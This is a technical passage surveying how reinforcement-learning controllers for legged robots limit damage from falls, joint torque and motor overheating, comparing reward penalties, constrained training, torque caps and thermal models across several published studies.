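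*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) protects the hands as well as the head, because both contain expensive, fragile parts. Its reward function penalises contact forces on these areas 1,000 times as heavily as those on the shins and shoulders. It also penalises joint reaction forces, which hold neighbouring parts of the robot together, and torques above the actuators' ratings. A separate network monitors the robot and switches control to the falling policy when a fall looks unavoidable, on average 0.41 seconds before impact. In simulation, this network mistook 0.06% of stable states for falls.

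The table gives average peak loads from more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the joints resist motion but have no target position.

| Response to a fall | Joint torque (N·m) | Joint reaction force (N) | Contact force (N) | Head or hand contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 613 | 4,096 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 402 | 3,064 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Damping mode | 304 | 2,844 | 3,138 | 56% |
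| SafeFall | 132 | 1,361 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues emphasise reductions of 78.4% in joint torque and 68.3% in contact force relative to the walking policy. Compared with damping mode, a simple precaution that needs no training, the reductions are 57% and 59%. Torque peaks still averaged 2.47 times the actuators' ratings, though the researchers argue that actuators can usually survive brief peaks of three to five times their rating.

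The test on a real G1 measured only impulse, which was 22.1% lower than in damping mode. Impulse should fall less than peak force, because a robot that hits the ground at a given speed has to lose the same momentum however softly it lands. A soft landing mainly spreads the force over a longer time. The measurement is therefore consistent with a large reduction in peak force but cannot confirm one.

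Training a robot to limit damage when it falls also takes a lot of computation. The collision takes up only a small part of each fall, so most of an episode provides little information about which movements prevent damage. Meng and colleagues shortened the episodes to 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, and still needed about 280 hours of GPU time, compared with three hours for the Go1's walking policy. The resulting policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage.

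In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) used earlier damage to their two-legged Disney robot to decide which parts to protect. Most of the damage had been to the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so they gave contact forces on these parts weights of 4, 3 and 2, compared with 1 for the pelvis and legs. The real robot then fell without damage in their demonstrations.

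Padding can help when no policy can act. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests of soft protectors on a humanoid, including one in which the robot lost power in the middle of a dance. The robot suffered no structural damage in repeated trials that combined the padding with learned falls. Olaf's foam body also absorbs some of the impact of a fall, and its arms and nose are attached by magnets so that they come off.

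It is less clear whether the same policy should perform the task and handle the fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to prevent falls, soften them and get the robot back up, and demonstrated it on a real G1. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three separate policies for acrobatics. One performs a flip, another abandons the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet, and the third protects the head and hands in a fall. At every step, the controller estimates whether the flip or the emergency landing can still succeed. It continues the flip for as long as that seems possible, then tries the landing, and uses the protective fall only if neither seems possible.

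Ju and colleagues simulated a G1 doing a front flip. At the strongest level of disturbance, its head hit the ground in 62% of trials with the flip policy, 17% with the emergency landing policy and 4% with the falling policy. They also trained a single policy on the flip reward minus the damage penalties. This policy had to learn when to give up on the flip, and one weight set the balance between finishing it and avoiding damage. The three-policy system completed more flips than the single policy and had less severe head impacts.

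## Torque penalties, energy penalties and hard limits

A robot that lands softly can still overheat its motors under a steady load. To discourage this, designers usually subtract a penalty for torque or energy from the reward at every step, or set a limit that the policy should not cross.

### Four measures of effort

A torque penalty usually adds up the squared torques of all the joints,

τ₁² + τ₂² + … + τₙ²,

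because Joule heating follows squared torque. An energy penalty usually adds up mechanical power, the rate at which the joints do work,

|τ₁ω₁| + |τ₂ω₂| + … + |τₙωₙ|,

where ω is the speed of a joint. Some rewards leave out the absolute values, so that a joint that brakes a movement cancels part of another joint's work.

Electrical power is what the robot draws from its battery. Ségas and colleagues modelled it on the Go2 as

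P = P_idle + heat in the windings + (τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + …).

The idle draw, P_idle, is 43.9 watts. The mechanical term does not use absolute values here because braking joints feed energy back into the robot's supply. At 25 °C, a hip or thigh motor produces 0.494 watts of heat per squared newton-metre of torque. A calf motor has extra gearing, so it produces only about 27% as much heat for the same joint torque.

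Cost of transport is power divided by weight times speed, P/(mgv), which makes robots of different sizes comparable. Carrying a 5 kg load at about 1 metre per second, the Go2 drew 244 watts under Ségas and colleagues' comparison policy (a cost of transport of 1.24) and 142 watts under their temperature-aware policy (0.71).

The table applies these measures to a single Go2 hip motor, leaving out the idle draw.

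| What the motor does | Squared torque | Mechanical power | Heat in windings | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 12 N·m without moving | 144 | 0 W | 71 W | 71 W |
| Drives with 4 N·m at 3 rad/s | 16 | 12 W | 8 W | 20 W |
| Brakes with 4 N·m at 3 rad/s | 16 | 12 W | 8 W | −4 W |

A penalty on mechanical power is zero for the motor that holds 12 newton-metres without turning, although this motor gets by far the hottest. Electrical power includes the heat, but when a motor brakes, the energy it returns can offset the heat in the total.

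Squared torque tracks the heat produced in a given motor. It leaves out friction, which adds about a quarter of a watt per radian per second on the Go2, and it penalizes a calf joint as much as a hip joint at the same torque, even though the calf joint produces much less heat. A penalty on motor torque also misses the shock of landing, which is why the football robots needed a separate penalty on peak loads on the knees.

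A robot can improve its cost of transport by moving faster, even if its motors work somewhat harder per metre, because it uses less idle energy over the same distance. For an unloaded Go2, the idle draw alone contributes 0.28 at 1 metre per second and 0.55 at half that speed. The measure is undefined when the robot stands still.

### Natural gaits from an energy penalty

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, showed how much an energy penalty can achieve with few other terms. They trained a 12-kilogram Unitree A1 with the reward

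r = −20|v_x − v_target| − v_y² − ω_yaw² − 0.04(τ₁ω₁ + … + τ₁₂ω₁₂) + 20v_target.

The first three terms penalise errors in forward speed, sideways drift and turning, and the last is a survival term. An error of 0.1 metres per second in forward speed subtracts 2 points, the same as 50 watts of mechanical power.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, and nobody had programmed any of these gaits. In simulation, the policies used 65%, 47% and 3% less energy per metre, respectively, than a conventional controller with preset footfalls. That controller was not optimised to save energy when swinging the legs, so the comparison favours the learned policies.

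Policies trained without the energy term tapped their feet rapidly, which the researchers warn can burn out motors. When the reward included the term, torque, changes in torque, joint speed and foot slip all fell during training, even though the reward had no separate, hand-tuned penalties for them.

The reward was not enough on its own to produce good gaits. Fu and colleagues got them by training on slightly uneven ground. When they used the same reward on perfectly flat ground, all ten attempts produced unnatural, unstable gaits. For rough terrain, which can damage hardware quickly, they suggest adding further penalties, such as one on ground impacts.

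Ségas and colleagues based their comparison policy on DreamWaQ, a 2023 method for walking without vision, whose reward penalises both joint power and an uneven distribution of power between joints. The policy walked in a crouch, which a power penalty does little to discourage, and overheated a loaded Go2 in 19 minutes. In their simulations, strengthening either power penalty worked less well than adding a squared-torque penalty.

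### How a sum hides the hottest joint

A squared-torque penalty also doesn't limit the heat in any single motor, because it sums over all the joints. Suppose each of a robot's twelve joints carries 4 newton-metres. The penalty is then proportional to 12 × 4² = 192. If the robot shifts its load so that one joint carries 12 newton-metres and the other eleven carry 2, the sum falls to 12² + 11 × 2² = 188. The penalty is slightly smaller, but the most heavily loaded motor now produces nine times as much heat as before, about 71 watts instead of 8 at the Go2's hip coefficient.

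Penalizing electrical power does not help, because total heat also falls slightly, from 95 to 93 watts. The lopsided robot's battery would last slightly longer, but a Go2 would overheat and shut down first, even with eleven of its motors running cooler.

Raising torques to a higher power makes the most heavily loaded joint count for more. With fourth powers, the even gait scores 3,072 and the lopsided one 20,912. A penalty on the differences between joints would also favour the even gait, but Ségas and colleagues object that a policy can reduce it by heating the cool joints. The penalty would be zero if all twelve joints carried 12 newton-metres.

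### Choosing a weight

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a nine-term reward for ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, and the training code is public. Before scaling by the time step, which affects every term equally, the policy earns up to 1 point for matching the commanded velocity and up to 0.5 for matching the commanded turn. The torque penalty is 0.00002 times the sum of the squared joint torques. If all twelve joints carry 20 newton-metres, that sum is 4,800 and the policy loses 0.096 points, about 6% of the most it can earn for following commands.

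The velocity reward is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error in metres per second. Halving every torque in this example would cut the heat by three quarters and raise the policy's reward by 0.072, but an error of about 0.14 metres per second would cancel that gain. So the policy should accept a smaller error to save that heat, but not a larger one.

Rudin and colleagues set that exchange rate by adjusting the weights until the robots' gait was acceptable, rather than deriving it from the cost of a motor. They had found that the robots often dragged a leg or carried their bodies too high or too low. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) say in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that this kind of tuning often takes several months.

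Weights also transfer poorly between robots. Kim and colleagues found a torque weight for one robot by trial and error, then scaled it by mass for six others. They still had to correct the weights by hand. The corrected weights, before scaling by mass, ranged from 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah. Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, report reducing the torque penalty when they moved from ANYmal to the much lighter A1.

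In principle, a designer could calculate the weight from the price of a replacement motor, the share of the motor's life that each squared newton-metre uses up, and the value of walking at the right speed. The price is easy to find, but the other two are seldom known. The share of life used up also changes with temperature. A burst of torque that does little harm to a cool motor may ruin one that is already close to its temperature limit, so no fixed weight can be right for both.

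A torque penalty has almost no effect if its weight is too low. The reward for Disney's Olaf robot included a squared-torque penalty with a weight of 0.001, alongside 20 points for survival. Without an additional temperature term, the robot's neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and Müller and colleagues stopped the test. According to their thermal model, a steady torque of 1.9 newton-metres is enough to heat this motor to 80 °C. The penalty for that torque is 0.0036 points per step. The reward also subtracts 40 times the squared error of each neck joint, so the policy should accept an error of only about half a degree to avoid the torque penalty.

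A penalty weight that is too high can keep the policy from learning the task. Fu and colleagues' robot first learned to stand still, which uses little energy, and only later began to walk. With a heavier penalty, it might never have walked. On the Go2, Ségas and colleagues found that policies learned to walk on all the terrains only when the weight on squared torque was at most 0.0003.

Heavy penalties can also make the total reward negative. The policy then does best by ending the episode quickly, for example by falling over. *SoloParkour* (2024), which describes a learned controller for climbing obstacles, avoids this with a survival term of 0.5 points per step and a floor of zero on the total. However, because of the floor, once penalties have reduced a step's reward to zero, more torque in that step doesn't lower it further.

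### Constrained reinforcement learning

An engineer can instead set a limit on torque and let the training program choose the penalty weight. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward J_R among those that keep a second quantity, J_C, at or below a limit d. J_C could be the share of time that a joint exceeds its rated torque.

A standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, trains the policy to maximise

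J_R − λ(J_C − d),

and updates the multiplier λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 2.5% of the time, the policy exceeds its torque rating 6.5% of the time, and η is 10. Then λ rises by 0.4, and violations become more expensive. If violations later fall to 1.5%, λ falls by 0.1. It settles where the policy just meets the limit, or at zero if the policy would respect the limit anyway.

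The multiplier is still a weight, but the designer no longer has to guess its value. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses this method on an energy-saving four-legged robot and a real robot arm, because the right balance between reward and cost is hard to find by hand. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a 7-kilogram robot called Minitaur learned directly on hardware, with a multiplier for a safety constraint. The researchers handled motor wear separately by filtering out command changes faster than about 5 cycles a second.

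Lagrangian training can be unstable because the multiplier adjusts only after the policy has broken the limit. The policy can then swing between breaking the limit and being too conservative. Kim and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to its settings, including the starting value of λ. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) takes a related approach, adapting the weights of the main reward and the penalties during training.

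Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier instead. Their algorithm maximises

J_R + log(d₁ − J_C1)/t + log(d₂ − J_C2)/t + …,

where t sets how steep the barrier is. Far from a limit, the logarithm hardly changes and the constraint has little influence. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The push away from the limit is inversely proportional to the remaining margin, so it is ten times as strong when a tenth of the margin is left. An untrained policy usually starts on the wrong side of some limits, where the logarithm does not exist. The program therefore loosens those limits to just beyond the policy's current cost and tightens them as it improves.

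Kim and colleagues used this method to train controllers for seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. They used three reward terms and eleven constraints, and could usually read the torque limits from the robot's description file. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, each joint of the four-legged Raibo exceeded its torque limit on average 0.2% of the time, or for about three seconds. The constraint allowed 2.5%. When the researchers doubled the reward's weight on torque in simulation, the policy still respected every limit, so they could adjust the reward without retuning the constraints.

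### Ending the reward when a policy breaks a limit

A simpler method is to end the episode when a joint exceeds its limit, so that the policy loses all later reward. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose joints should not apply more than 3 newton-metres. The policy learned nothing, because at the start of training the robot was always breaking at least one of its more than 60 limits. Every attempt ended immediately, so the algorithm had nothing to compare.

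Their solution was to take away only part of the future reward, depending on how badly the policy breaks the limit. For each constraint i, they calculate

δᵢ = pᵢ × min(excess / largest recent excess, 1),

and multiply all reward from that step on by 1 − δ, using the largest δᵢ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the policy can learn to recover. If a joint applies 3.5 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 2 and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.0625 and the policy loses about 6% of its future reward. After ten such steps in a row, a fifth of a second, it has lost nearly half. The method requires rewards that are never negative, because otherwise losing them could be an advantage.

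Chane-Sane and colleagues raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for torque and most other limits, which let the policy explore before the limits became strict. For knee or body collisions and foot forces above 50 newtons, they kept p at 1 throughout. In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained method, and the policy earned 15% more reward. The researchers reimplemented the competing method themselves and had to turn two of its constraints into rewards to make it learn, so a better-tuned version might have come closer.

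The real robot climbed stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform almost as high as its body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The researchers also trained a second version that treated following the commanded speed as another constraint, which succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Much of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, which the first version often did not attempt.

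Constraints have the advantage of physical units. An engineer can look up a torque limit in newton-metres, whereas a penalty weight of 0.00002 has no meaning outside its reward function. But a constraint still has to measure the right thing. Kim and colleagues' torque constraint counts how often a joint exceeds its limit, not by how much, so a violation of 1 newton-metre counts the same as one of 50, even though the larger one is much worse for fatigue.

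A limit also doesn't reward the policy for staying well below it. On Solo-12, the limit penalises a torque of 2.9 newton-metres no more than one of 0.5, even if the joint carries it for an hour. A policy can therefore always stay within a peak-torque limit and still overheat its motors. Kim and colleagues kept a squared-torque penalty in their reward, so lower torque still scores better inside the limits.

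### Torque caps and cut-outs

None of these training methods guarantees that the finished policy will respect a limit. A torque cap in the motor controller does guarantee this, at least for the torque the motor itself produces. If the policy's target calls for 12 newton-metres and the cap is 8, the controller limits the torque to 8. Many robots also have a firmware cut-out, such as the Go2's thermal shutdown. Rudin and colleagues sent their policy's commands to the real robot without any extra filtering or checks of this kind.

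A torque cap that protects the motors can make the robot fall. A Go2 carrying a 5 kg load weighs about 208 newtons in total. In a trot, two legs at a time carry this weight, or 104 newtons each. If each foot pushes along a line 10 centimetres from the knee, each knee needs about 10.4 newton-metres of torque. With a cap of 8 newton-metres, the two legs can support only 160 newtons, so the body accelerates downwards at about 2.3 metres per second squared and sinks 10 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. As the knees bend, the distance between the knee and the line of force usually grows, so stopping the fall takes even more torque.

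The policy may make things worse. It learned in a simulator where moving a target further away always produced more torque, but above the cap it doesn't, so the policy may command ever larger corrections and get the same 8 newton-metres each time. A full cut-out is more abrupt. If the motors lose all torque, a body 30 centimetres above the ground hits it in about a quarter of a second. The cut-out is also most likely to act when the motors are working hardest, perhaps halfway up a staircase, so a response to an overheated motor can cause a fall that breaks a joint.

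According to Ségas and colleagues, this is why engineers have mostly used temperature-based torque caps on robots that are bolted down or move slowly. A walking robot copes better with a cap that was also present in training, because the policy can learn to take smaller steps or keep its legs straighter. If the cap changes with temperature, it has to vary in training too, much as Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of worn joints. Ségas and colleagues also plan to add software that predicts motor temperatures and slows the robot down before the cap is needed.

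## Overheating motors and temperature-aware rewards

A robot shuts down when one of its motors gets too hot, but torque penalties and limits do not measure temperature. Several research groups have therefore added temperature to the simulator and the reward. This is difficult mainly because motors warm up far more slowly than policies learn.

Motors can take a long time to overheat. Lupu and colleagues kept getting overheating warnings from the knee motors on the smaller version of their Open Ant. When they loaded the robot heavily enough to stall its joints and commanded the motors to keep pushing, the motors took about 30 minutes to reach their 72 °C cut-off.

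### Why temperature gives so little signal

The simplest thermal model treats a motor as a single lump of material:

C × dT/dt = P − g(T − T_a).

T is the motor's temperature, T_a the temperature of its surroundings and P the heat it produces per second. C is the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree, and g is the heat that escapes per second for each degree of difference between T and T_a. A motor that starts at T_a initially warms at P/C degrees per second. It loses more heat as it gets hotter, so if the robot keeps moving in the same way, the motor's temperature settles at T_a + P/g, its thermal asymptote. The ratio C/g is the time constant, the time a motor takes to get about 63% of the way to its asymptote.

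Ségas and colleagues estimate that a Go2 motor has a heat capacity, C, of 421 joules per degree. Ten extra watts raise the motor's steady-state temperature by about 20 degrees, which implies a heat loss rate, g, of roughly 0.5 watts per degree and a time constant of about 14 minutes. The robot's body, which absorbs some of the motors' heat, would have a time constant of about 48 minutes on its own.

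A penalty on motor temperature can hardly distinguish a good gait from a bad one. After 20 seconds, the two gaits may leave a motor only half a degree apart, while two motors that began the episode in different states may differ by 30 degrees. A penalty on the rate of warming responds to torque immediately, but Ségas and colleagues object that it mixes the effect of the gait with that of the motor's starting temperature. A motor producing 20 watts warms by almost 3 °C a minute from cold and not at all once it reaches its steady temperature. The penalty for the same gait is therefore largest when the motor is cool and safe, and zero when it is hottest.

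### A barrier for Olaf's neck

Disney's Olaf has a large head on a slim neck, so small motors have to hold up a heavy load inside a warm costume. Müller and colleagues added a thermal model of the neck motors to the simulator and gave the policy their temperatures as inputs. The model is

dT/dt = −α(T − T_a) + βτ²,

where τ is torque. From 20 minutes of recordings, the researchers estimated α at 0.038, β at 0.377 and T_a at 43.94 °C. No room is that warm, so T_a presumably reflects the heat trapped around the motor. On a separate ten-minute recording, the model's predictions were off by 1.87 °C on average.

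The researchers set a limit of 80 °C. A motor can stay there only if it produces heat no faster than it loses it, so

τ² = 0.038 × (80 − 43.94) / 0.377 = 3.63,

which gives a torque of about 1.9 newton-metres. The motor can exceed this for a while when it is cool, but not indefinitely.

To turn the limit into something a policy can learn from, the researchers used a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast a quantity may approach its bound. The rule here is

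dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T),

with γ set to 0.312. A motor may warm quickly while it is far from 80 °C, but has to warm more slowly as it gets closer. If it always obeys the rule, it never crosses the limit. Above 80 °C the right-hand side is negative, so the motor has to cool. The reward subtracts 2 points for each degree per second by which a motor breaks the rule.

The table shows what this allows, assuming time is in seconds. The paper gives no unit for time, but seconds fits how quickly the real motor overheated.

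| Motor temperature | Fastest warming allowed | Highest torque without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 3.1 °C per second | 3.3 N·m |
| 75 °C | 1.6 °C per second | 2.7 N·m |
| 80 °C | none | 1.9 N·m |
| 82 °C | must cool by 0.6 °C per second | 1.5 N·m |
| 85 °C | must cool by 1.6 °C per second | 0 N·m |

The value of γ follows from the last row. At 85 °C, a motor cools fastest with no torque, at 0.038 × (85 − 43.94) = 1.56 °C per second. A higher γ would require faster cooling than that. For the same reason, the program treats any temperature above 85 °C as 85. It also treats anything below 70 °C as 70, which narrows the range the policy has to learn.

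This term is much stronger than the ordinary torque penalty in the same reward. At 80 °C, a torque of 2.7 newton-metres warms the motor by about 1.4 °C per second, and this term reduces the reward by 2.8 points, while the torque penalty reduces it by 0.007. The policy should allow an error of up to about 15 degrees in a neck joint to avoid losing 2.8 points.

Müller and colleagues tested two policies on a movement in which Olaf looks up and slowly turns his head from side to side. Without the temperature term, the neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds. With it, the policy used less torque from the start and tracked the movement almost as well. Near the temperature limit, it moved the head towards a more level position, which took extra torque at first but less afterwards. The researchers then repeated the movement for an hour. In the last minute, the motor averaged 77.3 °C and the joints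 were off by an average of 0.14 radians (8 degrees).

The barrier is only a penalty here, so the policy can still break the rule if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Control engineers often use barrier functions more strictly, in a filter that changes any command that would break the rule.

Olaf's neck is also an easier case than a robot dog's leg because its temperature can change a lot in the time a leg motor takes to warm by a degree. With α at 0.038 per second, the neck's thermal time constant is about 26 seconds, around a thirtieth of the rough figure for a Go2 motor.

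### Carrying a load on the Unitree A1

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, applied the barrier reward to all twelve leg motors of a Unitree A1. They used a thermal model of the whole robot, because the motors sit close enough together to warm each other. The policy received all twelve temperatures, and the limit was 60 °C.

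Training episodes lasted 20 seconds, too short for a cold motor to approach 60 °C. The program therefore gave the motors random starting temperatures of up to 70 °C, so that many episodes began close to the limit. It also added loads of up to 4 kilograms and steady pushes on the body, because an unloaded robot's motors rarely get hot enough to matter.

In an outdoor test, the robot carried 3 kilograms over flat ground at 1 metre per second. A policy trained without the temperature reward stopped after about 7 minutes, when the front-left knee motor overheated. The temperature-aware policy walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The motors started the two runs at different temperatures, which the researchers say they could not prevent outdoors. A difference of a few degrees at the start could noticeably change the 7-minute figure, but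 is unlikely to explain a run almost four times as long.

To find out how the policy reduced heating, Qian and colleagues compared the two gaits in simulation with a heavier, off-centre load. The temperature-aware robot stood taller and used less joint torque, but its feet pushed on the ground about as hard as with the other gait. A taller stance reduces torque because it brings the knee closer to the line of the force on the foot. Halving that distance halves the knee's torque and cuts its heat to a quarter.

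The robot walked this way even when its motors were cool. Qian and colleagues report that this cautious gait limited its mobility, especially on steep slopes and stairs.

Yuhang Wan and other members of the group proposed a remedy two months later, in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. They argue that agile walking and walking that keeps the motors cool are too different for one network to learn both. As evidence, they cite a policy with temperature inputs that they first trained to cross varied terrain. After they added a temperature penalty and continued training on the same terrain, the robot ended up standing still.

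Their alternative is a residual policy, a second network that corrects the output of the first. They trained an ordinary walking policy with no information about temperature and froze it. The target angle for each joint is then

target = default angle + ordinary policy's output + residual policy's output.

Only the residual policy receives the motor temperatures. Its reward function penalises warming and rewards cooling, with a weight that depends on each motor's temperature. Wan and colleagues describe this weight as almost zero at low temperatures and rising exponentially from around 50 °C. With their coefficient of 0.35 per degree, such a curve gives a weight of 0.03 at 50 °C, 0.5 at 58 °C and 1 at 60 °C, although the printed formula keeps the weight constant below 60 °C. A further penalty on the size of the residual policy's corrections keeps the robot close to its ordinary gait unless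 the motors get hot.

In simulation, a robot carried 3 kilograms up stairs and slopes, with 300 trials for each setting. When its motors started at 30 °C, the corrected policy crossed the terrain about as well as the ordinary one. When they started at 58 °C, the motors overheated in about 70% of trials under the ordinary policy and in fewer than 10% under the corrected one. But with the corrected policy, the hot robot drifted off its commanded course in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes, because turning away from the climb slowed the rise in temperature.

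The researchers also walked a real A1, carrying the same load, along a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. Under the ordinary policy, a front knee motor overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along. The researchers had fine-tuned a single temperature-aware policy on nearly flat ground because of the earlier failure, and it lost its balance going down stairs. The corrected policy completed the route in about 13 minutes. The hottest motor stayed below 50 °C on that walk, so it did not test the behaviour at 58 °C that caused the drifting in simulation.

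### Predicting where the temperature will settle

Ségas and colleagues penalise the asymptote of a motor's temperature, the value it would eventually settle at, instead of the temperature itself. A change of gait takes many minutes to show up in the temperature, but it changes the asymptote within a single stride.

A thermal model of the Go2 robot predicts the temperatures at which its parts eventually settle. The model has 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the body, and heat flows between neighbouring nodes and from each node to the air. Heat flows most easily between the calf and thigh motors of each leg, which sit side by side. The hip motors are deep in the body and lose less than half as much heat to the air as the others. Walking at 1 metre per second increases the cooling of the front motors by half. It increases the cooling of the rear motors by less, because they are behind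 the front legs.

The model has 22 parameters, which the researchers estimated from two runs of more than four hours each on one robot. Temperature recordings alone cannot determine these values, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and heat flow would leave the temperatures unchanged. The researchers therefore measured the robot's electrical power first. When they skipped this step, the fit estimated idle power at 18 watts instead of the measured 44. The full model was accurate to within 1 °C on average over 21 other recordings, which included a second robot, different gaits and loads of up to 10 kilograms.

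At the asymptote, each node loses exactly as much heat as it gains. This gives 13 linear equations with 13 unknown temperatures, which a computer can solve in microseconds. A simplified example with one calf and one thigh motor shows how it works. Suppose they receive 15 and 5 watts, lose 0.27 watts per degree to air at 30 °C, and exchange 0.335 watts per degree with each other. Then

0.27(T_calf − 30) + 0.335(T_calf − T_thigh) = 15

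0.27(T_thigh − 30) + 0.335(T_thigh − T_calf) = 5.

In the solution, the calf motor settles at about 72 °C and the thigh motor at about 62 °C. If the motors did not exchange heat, they would settle at about 86 and 49 °C. A model that treated each motor separately would wrongly predict that the calf motor was about to trigger the Go2's cut-out, and would leave out the heat the thigh motor receives from the calf motor.

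During training, the program averages squared torque and joint speed over about a second and solves the equations for a room at 30 °C. It uses the commanded walking speed instead of the actual one, so that the policy cannot collect reward by gaming the cooling term. It then converts each motor's asymptote to a score x, which is 0 at or below 40 °C and rises by 1 for every 40 degrees above that. The reward subtracts 0.2 times a soft maximum of the twelve scores,

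((x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20).

The high power makes the soft maximum depend mostly on the hottest motors, so the robot cannot offset one hot joint by keeping the others cool. If all twelve motors would settle at 60 °C, each score is 0.5 and so is the soft maximum. If one would settle at 80 °C and the other eleven at 50 °C, the average score falls to 0.31, but the soft maximum rises to 0.88. A true maximum would also rise, but it would give the algorithm no incentive to cool the second-hottest motor until that motor became the hottest.

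Ségas and colleagues switched on this penalty a third of the way through training, after the policy had learned to cross the terrain. They also removed the reward terms for joint power, power distribution and body height. The robot still learned to stand tall, because straighter legs reduce the torque in the calves.

In simulation with a 5-kilogram load, the asymptote penalty lowered the highest asymptotic motor temperature from an average of 131 °C under the comparison policy to 72 °C. Adding a squared-torque penalty to the comparison policy, at the highest weight that still let it learn all the terrains, lowered the temperature to 80 °C. This simpler penalty therefore achieved 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. With its weight halved to 0.1, the asymptote penalty did no better than the squared-torque penalty.

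On the real robot, they compared the asymptote policy only with the original comparison policy:

| Test | Comparison policy | Asymptote policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, 5 kg load | Overheated after 19 minutes | Emptied the battery after 174 minutes |
| Room temperature | 22 °C | 26 °C |
| Factory circuit, no load | Overheated after 25 laps (111 minutes) | Emptied the battery after 47 laps (193 minutes) |
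| Room temperature | 23 °C | 25 °C |

The 239-metre circuit included a steep staircase and a ramp. The cooler rooms favoured the comparison policy, so room temperature cannot explain the asymptote policy's advantage. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are so large that ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain them.

Predicting asymptotes may not have been necessary to get this result. The policy with the squared-torque penalty was never run on the real robot, and it might also have walked until the battery was empty. For the asymptote policy, the simulated asymptotes were 4.6 °C too low with the load and 0.8 °C too low without it. If the squared-torque policy had the same 4.6 °C gap, its hottest motor would settle at about 81 °C in a 26 °C room, still below the 86 °C cut-out. The asymptote policy's hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the cut-out, which would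 leave more room for error.

In simulation, the extra margin came with a velocity error on stairs 18 to 19% higher than under the comparison policy, an increase of 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second at a commanded 0.8. The squared-torque penalty caused a similar increase, so Ségas and colleagues attribute the higher error to using less torque rather than to their method. On uphill slopes, however, the asymptote policy ended up 20% closer to where it should have been.

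### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most in how the robot behaves when it is cool.

| Design | Which policy receives temperatures | What the reward penalises | Behaviour with cool motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier reward on the A1 | The walking policy | Warming too fast for the remaining margin | Cautious |
| Residual policy on the A1 | Only the correcting policy | Warming, mostly in hot motors | Close to the ordinary gait |
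| Asymptote reward on the Go2 | None | The highest predicted asymptotes | The same as with hot motors |

No study has compared these methods on the same robot. The A1 walked for 26 minutes and the Go2 for 174 minutes, but they had different loads and temperature limits, and both runs ended only because the battery ran out.

For long patrols at a steady pace, the asymptote reward seems the best choice. It needs no temperature readings, and training does not depend on the motors' starting temperature. It suits short bursts of effort less well, because it penalises a ten-second climb as though the robot would climb for hours. The residual policy can use the full strength of cool motors for such a climb, but it takes two rounds of training, and the robot may leave the path when the motors are hot.

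A policy that receives no temperatures also can't react to an unusually hot day. Each extra degree of room temperature raises the temperatures at which the motors level off by about a degree, so the Go2's 14-degree margin at 26 °C would shrink to about 4 degrees at 36 °C. The policy would keep the robot walking the same way until the cut-out stopped it. Speed-limiting software of the kind Ségas and colleagues plan could fill this gap.

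All of these designs depend on a thermal model that may become inaccurate as the motors age. *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) compared a new motor with one that had been used for over half a year and no longer turned well. After 90 seconds under the same load, their housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C. The paper's controller for a humanoid updates the model while the robot runs, adjusting five parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and measured housing temperatures. A large change in those parameters can also indicate a failing motor.

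### Simpler gait changes and liquid cooling

Designers can sometimes fix overheating without a thermal model if they know why a particular joint gets hot. On the Go2-W, a Go2 with wheels in place of feet, heat built up in the hips. Matsuzawa and colleagues report in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* that the robot's legs gradually spread outwards as it rolled, which seemed to increase the load on the hips. They suspected that lifting each foot from time to time would bring the legs back in, so they trained a policy to do that. At an outdoor robotics event in 2025, the robot covered about 2.8 kilometres without overheating forcing it to stop. It still needed a separate policy for stairs and other rough ground, and that policy concentrated heat in the same way as the manufacturer's controller.

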